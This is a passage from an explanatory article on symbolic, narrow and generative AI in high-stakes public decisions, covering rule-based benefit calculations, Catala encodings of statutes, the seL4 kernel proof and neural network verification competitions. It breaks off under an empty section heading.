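# Symbolic and Generative AI: Control, Error and Scope in High-Stakes Public Uses

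## What symbolic, narrow and generative systems are

Public offices use computer programs to calculate taxes, award benefits and answer letters. Many of these programs apply rules that people wrote. Others are models fitted to a large number of examples, and the best known of these, such as ChatGPT, accept almost any text and respond in fluent prose. The two kinds fail in different ways and need different checks, which matters most where an error can make someone lose their income or legal status.

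A *symbolic system*, or rule-based system, is a program that produces its output by applying explicit, human-readable rules to structured facts, meaning facts already stored in named fields such as "date of birth" or "weekly income". The tax calculator on a government website is a familiar example. A much-studied early one is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, divides such a program into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. A typical MYCIN rule has this form: if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true. The original program had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe's chapter *Details of the Consultation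 System*.

A *narrow system* does one task, with a fixed and limited set of inputs and outputs. Its makers may write it as rules or train it on examples. The tax calculator is narrow, and so is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) calls AlphaFold arguably the greatest achievement of AI so far.

A *generative model* is a large learned model that produces text, images or code from open-ended input by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Sampling means drawing an outcome at random, with likelier outcomes drawn more often. ChatGPT, a familiar example, runs on a large language model (LLM), which is a generative model for text. The LLM assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word or piece of a word. The program picks one candidate, adds it to the text and repeats.

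The symbolic approach is the oldest of these, and Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, dates its main period from about 1956 to 2010. In the mid-1960s Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data, and MYCIN grew out of it. Both were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge in explicit form. Newell, in the *Foreword* to the MYCIN book, called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems, though he added that its own laboratory gave DENDRAL that honour. Expert systems spread through industry in the 1980s, but people had to supply all their facts and rules because the programs could not learn patterns from data. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this limit as the reason they never became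 general. Researchers turned to systems that learn from examples. d'Avila Garcez dates the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, from 2015, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described hand-coded rules as old-fashioned. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) recounts that the learned systems of that period depended on large amounts of human-labelled data. Generative models learn the structure of the data itself. A language model is trained to predict the next word in existing text, and the text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The transformer, a network design from 2017, let developers train such models on a very large scale, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

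### Three distinctions

Floridi compares symbolic and generative AI in a table. The symbolic column lists rules that engineers wrote, deterministic inference and fully structured input. The generative column lists learning from huge bodies of data, probabilistic sampling and unstructured input. The table is a fair description of two traditions, but it becomes misleading if a reader assumes that the entries in a column imply one another, because they involve three separate questions: whether people wrote the program's knowledge or a computer learned it, how broad the program's scope is, and whether it gives the same output each time it gets the same input.

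AlphaFold shows that a learned system can be narrow. Like ChatGPT, it is trained on data, but it takes in a description of a protein and returns a predicted structure, so a user cannot ask it about housing law. It belongs in neither of Floridi's columns. *AI beyond ChatGPT* accordingly groups AlphaFold with "narrow AI" and contrasts it with LLMs, although both rest on neural networks.

Cyc is the opposite case, a hand-written program of enormous breadth. Lenat (1995), who led the project, described it as an expert system whose domain covers all everyday objects and actions. Its entries include the facts that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023) report in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that the staff had written tens of millions of such assertions by hand, over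 four decades and some 2,000 person-years. These are the project's own figures, but Liu, a critic, gives a similar count in *Cyc*, an essay that its abstract presents as an obituary. Liu counts 30 million rules and 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence that general intelligence came of them.

A program can hold rules about nearly everything and still need people to prepare each case for it. MIT Technology Review reported that Cyc had identified a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart placed two people next to each other some years earlier, and one of its common-sense rules is that people who sit together know each other. But before Cyc could do this kind of work for a client, its staff had to interview experts, read the client's documents and enter what they found.

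Whether a system is repeatable doesn't depend on either of the other two distinctions. A pocket calculator is repeatable because the same keys give the same result. ChatGPT often answers the same question in different ways. D'Avila Garcez describes an LLM as a function, a fixed procedure that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word. Chance enters when the program draws a word according to those probabilities, not in the learned function itself. An operator can remove that source of variation by making the program always take the most likely word, and the model is still learned and just as broad. A twenty-line hand-written program that allots school places by lottery is neither learned nor broad, yet it gives a different list on every run.

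Variation over time is a separate issue. Lenat and Marcus cite a finding that language models changed from one month to the next in how they judged whether a number was prime. Such a change need not come from sampling. A developer who replaces a model but keeps its name would produce the same effect, as would a ministry that loads a new edition of its rules.

A symbolic system can apply its rules consistently and still reach a wrong conclusion. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* is right that expert systems apply rules consistently, but it does not follow that they reach "sound conclusions and optimal decisions", as the paper claims. MYCIN's developers relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often find an answer but carry no guarantee, because few problems in medicine have a practical procedure that always works. Lenat and Marcus likewise grant that every step of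 Cyc's logic can be flawless and its conclusion still false, because premises such as "people love their children" are only generally true, and exceptions accumulate over a long chain of them.

*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) goes further and describes symbolic systems as fully predictable. A program that applies a tax threshold is predictable in the everyday sense, because a clerk can work out the answer in advance by hand. Cyc is predictable only in principle. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from its assertions could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, too many for a person to check beforehand. The description fits programs that are hand-written, small and repeatable, as many in public administration are.

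### The allowance example

Under a hypothetical weekly allowance, a resident with savings of at most 10,000 receives 120 a week, minus half of any weekly income above 200, but never less than zero. Everyone else receives nothing.

One woman applies twice, first on the official form and then by letter. On the form, she states that she is a resident with savings of 4,000 and a weekly income of 260. Her letter gives the same facts in her own words and adds that her mother has placed 7,000 in her account for a roof repair.

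A rule-based system applies the rule to the entries "resident", 4,000 and 260 to calculate a weekly amount. It has no field for information about mothers or roofs, so the letter can affect the result only after somebody has turned it into entries on the form.

A narrow learned system would answer a different fixed question. The office might train one on past forms and a record of which awards its officers later had to correct. The system would then estimate, from the same three entries and again without the letter, whether this application resembles those whose awards needed correcting.

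A generative model can take the letter as it stands, along with the text of the rule. Its task is much larger because it must work out what the woman should receive and write the office's reply. To do this, it has to find the relevant facts in her letter, decide whether the 7,000 counts as her savings and do the arithmetic. The rule does not define savings, so deciding whether the 7,000 counts requires a judgment that the office itself may not have made yet.

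### Specification, scope, control and audit

A *specification* states which output is correct for each input, and people check a system against it. Floridi writes it as Spec(x), the correct output for input x. The allowance rule is a complete specification for the form, because any combination of the three entries determines one amount. The letter has no complete specification until someone decides how the office should treat money that a relative has put in an applicant's account.

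Real statutes leave gaps of this kind too. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of a 1981 citizenship law into rules a computer could run. Where the act used a phrase it did not define, such as "good character", their program gave a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The translation also revealed a case the drafters seem not to have foreseen. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as a citizen unless the contrary is shown, but makes no provision for parents who are found later and turn out not to qualify.

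Sergot and colleagues argued that putting a law into rules is closer to writing a specification than to programming, and they compared the result to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A programmer can derive a program rigorously from a specification, but people arrive at the specification itself by trial and error. A system is therefore "correct" only relative to its specification, and a program that matches its specification on every input will still misapply the law if the specification misstates it.

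*Scope* is the range of inputs that a system accepts and outputs that it can produce. Floridi illustrates the extremes of scope with a calculator for single-digit sums and GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Small scope can be a reason to trust a system. Lenat and Marcus list sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI would need, including explanation and knowledge of its own limits, and observe that a calculator has almost none of them. People trust it anyway because they know what it is for. Floridi conjectures that wide scope always requires giving up some certainty, but this has not been proved. Engineers also build *hybrid systems*, which combine a learned model with symbolic components in the hope of getting both wide scope and dependable rules.

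Writers on generative models often call their inputs *high-dimensional*. The dimension of an input is the number of separate values needed to describe it. The allowance form has three, and an applicant's savings count as one of them however large they are. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million, because each pixel needs a value for red, one for green and one for blue. A 200-word letter has 200 places, each of which can hold any of many thousands of words.

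*Control* is the ability of those responsible for a system to set, predict and correct what it does. In the allowance program, an official who wants a higher savings limit changes one number and can work out on paper beforehand who will gain. d'Avila Garcez argues that users of AI should similarly be able to interpret a system, ask it what-if questions and intervene, and that a very large, opaque LLM lets them do none of these. In his view, making a human formally responsible for the final decision does not provide these abilities, since that person can be blamed without having any means of understanding the output.

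How much control people have over a system depends on its breadth as well as on whether they wrote its rules or it learned them. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* describes simpler learned systems as far easier to control than LLMs. Hand-written rules also become hard to manage as their number grows. Cyc's staff, for example, rely on software that warns them when a new assertion appears to contradict something already in the knowledge base.

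An *audit* is an examination, by someone other than the builder, of how a system reached its outputs and whether they were right. Cyc helps an auditor see how it reached an output because it produces a step-by-step trace of each argument, with the origin of every fact and rule in it. The trace does not guarantee that the facts are true, but it shows the auditor which ones to check. A generative model's explanation, by contrast, may be invented. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer and received a reference that combined a real journal, the names of people who had published in it and an article that did not exist. This was a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement produced by a generative model. An auditor could ask such a model how it had treated the mother's 7,000, but the reply would be more generated text, with no assurance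 that it described the steps behind the award.

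## How a rule-based system reaches a decision and how it is checked

A rule-based program works out an award in separate steps and can record each one in a trace for an auditor to read.

### From facts to a decision

The program starts from the facts on the form, where the woman in the allowance example entered "resident", savings of 4,000 and a weekly income of 260. Suppose its programmers have split the allowance rule into four smaller rules:

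1. An applicant who is a resident with savings of at most 10,000 is eligible. Any other applicant is not.
2. Excess income is weekly income minus 200, or zero if the income is 200 or less.
3. An eligible applicant receives 120 minus half the excess income, but never less than zero.
4. An applicant who is not eligible receives zero.

The inference engine looks for rules that it has enough facts to apply. Rules 1 and 2 need only the entries on the form, so the engine applies them first and adds their conclusions to the facts. Rule 3 needs both of those conclusions and can now run. The engine stops when no rule adds anything new. This way of working, from the known facts towards a conclusion, is *forward chaining*. The trace for this case has three lines:

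| Step | Rule | Facts used | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | resident (form), savings 4,000 (form) | eligible |
| 2 | Rule 2 | income 260 (form) | excess income 60 |
| 3 | Rule 3 | eligible (step 1), excess income 60 (step 2) | award 120 − 30 = 90 |

An auditor can redo the arithmetic by hand and trace every figure back to the form. If the woman thinks the 90 is wrong, she can say whether she disputes an entry or a rule.

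*Backward chaining* starts from the question instead. To find the award, the engine looks for rules that set one and finds rules 3 and 4, which both depend on eligibility. Rule 1 determines eligibility from residence and savings. No rule supplies those facts, so the program asks the applicant for them. If she says she is not a resident, the award is zero and the program never asks about her income. Forward chaining suits an office that already has the completed form, while backward chaining suits an interview. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, worked backwards from what to prescribe and asked the doctor for findings as its rules required them. The doctor could also ask it to justify its recommendation (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*).

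### Testing a change before release

Suppose the office plans to raise the savings limit from 10,000 to 12,000. Only rule 1 mentions the limit, so the change can affect only residents with savings above 10,000 and up to 12,000. Those with an income of 440 or more still receive nothing, because half of their excess income is at least 120. Everyone else in the group gains up to 120 a week. This reasoning covers every possible applicant, including people who have never applied.

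To find names and costs, the office can run the old and new versions on its stored forms and list every case where the awards differ. If an applicant with savings of 3,000 appears on the list, the programmers have changed something by mistake. The list will leave out people who never applied because they knew they had too much in savings, so it may understate the cost.

Many mistakes in rules like these show up only at a threshold. If a programmer writes "less than 10,000" instead of "at most 10,000", the program is wrong only for someone with savings of exactly 10,000. Testing a random sample of applicants would probably miss the error. Testers therefore choose values on and just past each threshold, such as 10,000 and 10,000.01.

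Reading the code is a weaker check. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, gave 18 law students a piece of American tax law as program code and planted an error in it by replacing a ≤ sign with ≥. After ten minutes of reading and fifteen minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but five of those seven had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues call the result very encouraging, since none of the students had programmed before and most were probably unfamiliar with American tax law.

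Tests can miss errors too, even when they run every line of a program. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a program that divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Testing it with x = 4, y = 2 and then x = 8, y = 16 runs both divisions without error, but x = 0, y = −1 makes it divide by zero.

### Writing statutes as code

The allowance rule fits in a sentence or two, but statutes usually state a general rule and then modify it, sometimes pages later. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their main home exclude the profit from their taxable income. Later paragraphs cap the exclusion at $250,000 and double the cap for some married couples. Others deny the exclusion to anyone who used it on another sale in the previous two years. The higher cap still applies to some surviving spouses who sell within two years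 of their spouse's death.

In an ordinary programming language, a programmer would normally gather all of this into one block of code, which no longer follows the order of the law and is hard for a lawyer to compare with it. Merigoux and colleagues worked with lawyers to design Catala, a language meant to avoid this. A Catala programmer places each piece of code beside the paragraph it implements and labels it as a general rule or an exception. When the program runs on a test case, it can produce a log showing where in the statute each definition it used comes from. The log is a trace like the one for the allowance, with legal references added.

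In Catala, the general rule gives the value if its condition holds and no exception applies. If exactly one exception applies, that exception gives the value. If two apply and the law has not ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict, even when both would give the same result.

In French agencies, according to interviews by Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers wrote a detailed description of the calculation in ordinary language and programmers turned it into code, often without ever looking at the statute. The description left so much unclear that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Merigoux (2022) argues in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the difficulty arises because the machine cannot reason about law, so the programmer must capture both the letter and the intent of the text. With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute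 together.

Encoding the law this way was slow because the participants considered every situation that could arise. Four two-hour sessions covered about 15 per cent of Section 121, though that part contained its most used exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues estimate that a small team could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years, but this is a large extrapolation from part of one section.

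Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the entire French family benefits calculation, which is spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. Their program and the government's online benefits simulator gave the same results on test cases. They found an error only when they read the simulator's source code. It applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom the law exempts. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error after they reported it. A later project, *Experience report*, took on the harder task of replicating the program that a French agency already used to calculate housing benefits.

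### Searching for gaps and contradictions

Contradictions between rules often appear only in unusual cases, which people writing tests by hand tend to overlook. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024) built CUTECat, a tool that looks for these cases automatically. Their example is a simplified income tax with a standard rate of 20 per cent. Households earning at most 10,000 dollars pay 10 per cent and households with three or more children pay 15 per cent, but no rule sets the rate for a household in both groups.

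CUTECat might begin with a household that has an income of 50,000 and no children. It runs the tax program and records the conditions that led to the result, namely an income above 10,000 and fewer than three children. It then reverses one condition and passes the new set to a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions or shows that none exist. The solver might return the same income with three children, which leads to the 15 per cent rate. Further reversals produce a household with a low income and three children. Both exceptions now apply, and CUTECat reports the conflict with an example that a lawyer can examine. It continues until it has tried every path through the program or runs out of time. The number of paths is finite because Catala programs have no loops.

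To satisfy the condition "income above 10,000", the solver may return 10,000.01. That value tests the boundary well but is awkward for a lawyer to calculate with. CUTECat can have the solver return a round number instead, but the test is then no longer right at the threshold.

Goutagny and colleagues planted errors in 20 copies of the French housing benefits program by deleting exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. The tool CUTECat found the errors in all 20, in about half a second each on average. It is designed to detect these kinds of error, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect others. The researchers suggest using it to check amendments before they become law.

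CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for the unaltered rental housing program in under seven hours and found one real conflict. The law has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a bedroom with roommates. Merigoux had already found this conflict by hand. The administration considered the case unlikely and never said which rule should apply, so the program still has no answer for it.

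CUTECat also produced households that cannot exist, such as overseas households in a housing zone that does not seem to occur overseas, and only someone who knows the subject can rule these out. A more serious limit is that it cannot detect a misreading of the law. If a programmer enters 25 per cent where the law sets 15, the rules contain no contradiction, and the program applies the wrong percentage in every case. A lawyer has to compare the results with the statute, and nobody can do that by hand for 186,390 cases.

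### Proving a program correct

Formal verification goes further than testing because it proves that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. The seL4 project did this for an operating system's kernel, the part that runs with full control of the machine and where any bug can do unlimited damage. The kernel is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, because its designers moved as much as possible into ordinary programs outside it.

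Klein and colleagues began with an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler choose any task that is ready to run. A second, more detailed specification adds the method, which in the scheduler's case is a search through tasks in order of priority. They proved that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one permits, and then that the C code does only what the detailed one permits. The C code therefore stays within the abstract specification whatever programs run on the kernel, including programs written to attack it. People wrote the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

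The second stage of the proof uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automated analysis had found only 16 of them. Most came from typing errors, misreadings of the specification or incomplete updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives about 22 person-years for the verification, while Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 for the whole project, including design and code. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the cost at 350 dollars a line and calls this too high for most systems. It also reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. On that estimate, a specification ten times as long needs a hundred times the work, which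 is a strong reason to divide a large system into small parts and verify each separately.

Changes require more verification work, and the size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much. Klein and colleagues once added a feature that combined existing operations, which took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5 per cent of the code but broke properties that much of the proof depended on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. An office that wanted to verify a benefits program would face this problem each time the law changed.

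The original proof assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the compiler that turns C into machine instructions all worked correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a later proof removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The other assumptions remain, and the proofs also require that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

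The seL4 project says that since 2009 nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. The project has found defects in unverified code, including the startup code, and in its assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own record, but it also cites an outside test of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code. By early 2011 they had not succeeded, although they had succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

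A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so the seL4 developers still test verified code to check that it does what they intended. Merigoux and colleagues proved that the central steps in translating a Catala program into an ordinary one preserve its meaning, and in doing so found that the theorem they had first set out to prove was false. Their proof covers a simplified version of the language and cannot show that a Catala program represents the statute correctly.

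### Where the rules run out

Someone still has to turn the woman's letter into entries on the form. If a clerk counts the 7,000 from her mother as savings, the total becomes 11,000 and her award falls from 90 to zero. The trace shows no error in either case, even though the clerk's decision, made before the program started, determined the award.

Legal terms that require judgement pose a similar difficulty. Merigoux and colleagues restrict Catala to law that is not expected to require it, such as tax, pensions and family benefits. If a statute allows "reasonable" housing costs, a programmer can replace the word with a limit such as 900 a month, but this changes the law. Alternatively, the programmer can add a yes-or-no field for an official to complete, which leaves the judgement outside the program. Even "two years" requires a decision, because Catala stores durations as a number of days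 and a leap year has an extra day.

Cases that the drafters did not foresee may get no answer or a wrong one. A Catala program stops when no rule applies or when two conflict, which at least alerts an official. The allowance program has a default rule for everyone else, so it always gives an amount. An applicant still waiting for a decision on her residence has to choose "resident" or "not resident" on the form. If she chooses "not resident", she receives zero, even if nobody decided how the office should treat people in her position.

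The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. Ten exceptions to a general rule form 45 pairs that could conflict, and a hundred form 4,950. Large programs can also become unreadable, even though people wrote every line. Merigoux and colleagues describe the system that calculates French income tax as 80,000 lines in a language used nowhere else, plus 6,000 lines of C that manipulate tens of thousands of shared variables. They conclude that only the handful of experts who maintain it can audit it.

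### MYCIN, Cyc and the cost of knowledge

MYCIN's rules were also open to inspection, but in medicine there was often no agreed right answer to check them against. Yu and colleagues therefore asked specialists to judge its advice. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty members, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all ten sets without knowing who had made them or that one came from a computer.

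The specialists found 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5 per cent for the five faculty members and 30 per cent for the student. MYCIN and three of the faculty members chose drugs that were effective against the organism in all ten cases. However, MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The results support the claim that MYCIN performed about as well as specialists on this task, but not that it was better.

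The judges disagreed with one another, which helps explain why the winning score was only 65 per cent. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight judges prescribed penicillin. The other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable, so no program could have satisfied all eight.

Yu and colleagues credit MYCIN's performance largely to its detailed knowledge of meningitis. Its developers had drawn this knowledge from specialists, published cases and hundreds of hospital records, and had to keep it up to date. The Cyc project attempted something similar for everyday knowledge. In 1995 Lenat reported that about a hundred person-years of work had produced roughly a million hand-written assertions. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post quoting Liu's essay, Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would learn for itself by reading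 and experimenting.

In 2016 Lenat spoke to MIT Technology Review of the "doneness" of Cyc, which a company called Lucid had begun to sell. Stephen Wolfram, a scientist and software developer who knew Lenat, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but adds that he never managed to use it himself. The project's output does not suggest that Cyc ever began to learn for itself. A million assertions in a hundred person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and Liu's later totals of 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years come to 15,000. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a system that had begun to learn for itself should have shown a much larger increase.

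## How the size of the input space affects checking and error

A computer can often fit a working model to past cases much faster than people can write rules by hand, but the model is usually harder to check. How much harder depends largely on how many inputs it has. With only a few inputs, people can sometimes read the whole model, or prove facts about its output for every situation in which it will be used.

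### Learned models that people can read

Suppose the office in the allowance example wants to predict which awards its officers will later have to correct. A computer searches the old forms and produces a *scoring model*, which adds up points. An application gets one point if weekly income is within 20 of the 200 threshold and two points if savings are above 9,000. An officer reviews any application with two points or more. The woman with savings of 4,000 and an income of 260 scores zero. The computer chose the conditions and the points, but anyone can read the model in a few seconds and work out a score by hand.

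An auditor cannot tell from reading the model whether the old records were sound. If officers used to examine people with high savings more closely, they will have found more errors among them, and the two points partly reflect that habit. An auditor who can see the points at least knows to ask whether this happened.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for using interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. Developers often build a second, simpler model to explain a black box's outputs. Rudin pointed out that the simpler model cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. Some explanations must therefore be wrong,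 and people cannot tell whether the one they receive is correct.

Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models are less accurate. She argued that the difference is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful fields. One of her examples is a short list of rules that a computer learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that some American courts use.

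The main reply is that accuracy should come before explainability where the two conflict. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already rely on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands, provided that trials show they work. This argument is strongest for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or letter means little and short lists of rules do badly. It is weaker for a benefits form, because a claimant who appeals needs to know the reason for one particular decision, while a trial shows only that a treatment works on average.

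On structured data, a general-purpose language model can be harder to interpret and less accurate than a narrower model. In *Large Language Models Are Less Effective at Clinical Prediction Tasks Than Locally Trained Machine Learning Models* (2025), Brown, Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a narrow method that combines many small decision trees. The trees made better predictions from hospital records, and their probabilities were closer to how often the outcomes occurred. Both language models are now old, so the gap may have changed. The trees' main advantage was that they were trained on the same kind of records they were tested on.

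### Proving properties of a network with five inputs

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. A prototype uses 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of two values that its designers fixed in advance. Each network takes five other numbers, which describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a strong left turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading them reveals little, so the networks have to be checked in another way.

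In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to prove that such a network has a stated property. One property they tested is that the network must not give the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This is only a partial specification, since it leaves open which way to turn. But it applies to every combination of speeds and distances within the stated ranges, including those that nobody has flown or simulated.

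Reluplex is a solver, like the one that searches for conflicts between tax rules. It either finds an input that violates the property (a counterexample) or proves that none exists.

The difficulty of checking a neural network comes from the *ReLU* function, max(0, x), which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The weighted sums alone would form a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But ReLU gives each neuron two possible states, on or off, so 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how these combinations make the search grow exponentially.

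Reluplex postpones the choices, as a network with two neurons can illustrate. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron outputs max(0, x), the second outputs max(0, −x), and the network adds the two. The goal is to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.

The solver searches for a sum above 1. At first it ignores the link between each neuron's input and output, and requires only that each output lie between 0 and 1. It can then choose x = 0 and set both outputs to 1, for a sum of 2. Both neurons are now inconsistent, because an input of 0 should give an output of 0. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the algorithm temporarily allows such inconsistencies and tries to repair them. If repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into cases. When x is zero or more, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so the sum is at most 1. When x is negative, the first neuron outputs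 0 and the second outputs −x, so the limit is the same. Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves the property.

According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex can often safely disregard many of the ReLU conditions, which cause most of the difficulty. Many neurons in a large network therefore never need to be split into separate cases. Even so, the original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

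### How large the verified networks are now

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, where the organisers run every entry on the same problems. The 2026 round included 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each with a 116-second limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46 questions.

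The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, roughly ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for VGG16. However, each property concerned small changes to a single photograph, such as slightly altering one pixel or every pixel, so a proof for one photograph does not cover any other. The table compares the winner's results on six sets of networks.

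| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Range that each property covers | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | many flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | all inputs within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | all inputs within fixed limits | 32 of 32 |
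| VGG16 | about 150,000 | 138 million | small changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to one picture | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to one picture | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The number of parameters does not explain these results. Tools could check lattice networks with as many as 67 million parameters across their whole input range because the networks have only two inputs. Their special structure also makes them easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size might be harder to check. For the image networks, each property in the table covers at most the neighbourhood of one picture.

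The transformer results suggest that language models, which use the same basic design, would also be hard to verify. The test's proposers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, but α,β-CROWN still settled only 123 of the 200 questions in the time allowed. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the proposers note that this test may not expose false proofs. On other tests, the organisers counted ten of ACT's results as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

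In one test involving text, a language model turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network sorted them, for example by whether a user was asking if the chatbot was human. For each sentence, the researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting points. The tools had to prove that the small network gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tool proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof covers only the small network, so it guarantees nothing if the language model places an unforeseen rewording outside the box.

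The verification tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 had at least one result that the organisers marked as incorrect or unsupported, including the winner, which had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The organisers can easily expose a false claim that a property fails by running the supposed counterexample through the network, but a false claim of proof is much harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future tools to produce proofs that another program can check, as is already possible with the proof about the seL4 kernel. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network very close to the limit of a property may behave differently in use.

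### Counting the possible inputs

A system with five inputs can be tested very thoroughly. If each input is tested at 100 values, there are 100^5, or ten billion, combinations, and a computer that tests a million a second would finish in less than three hours. This would not prove the system correct, because an error could lie between two of the tested values.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^50, or about 10^235, possible messages of 50 tokens. The same computer would need about 10^229 seconds to test them all, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Most of these messages are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^200 made sense, about 10^35 would be left, which is still too many to test.

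An official form can also have too many possible sets of answers to test them all. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020), a review of the mathematics, gives the example of n yes-or-no questions, which have 2^n possible sets of answers. Thirty questions have about a billion, and a hundred have about 10^30. A rule-based program with a hundred fields can still be manageable to check, because each rule usually depends on only a few of them. A neural network usually mixes all its inputs together, so the effect of changing one may depend on all the rest.

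### Why errors can lie close to correct answers

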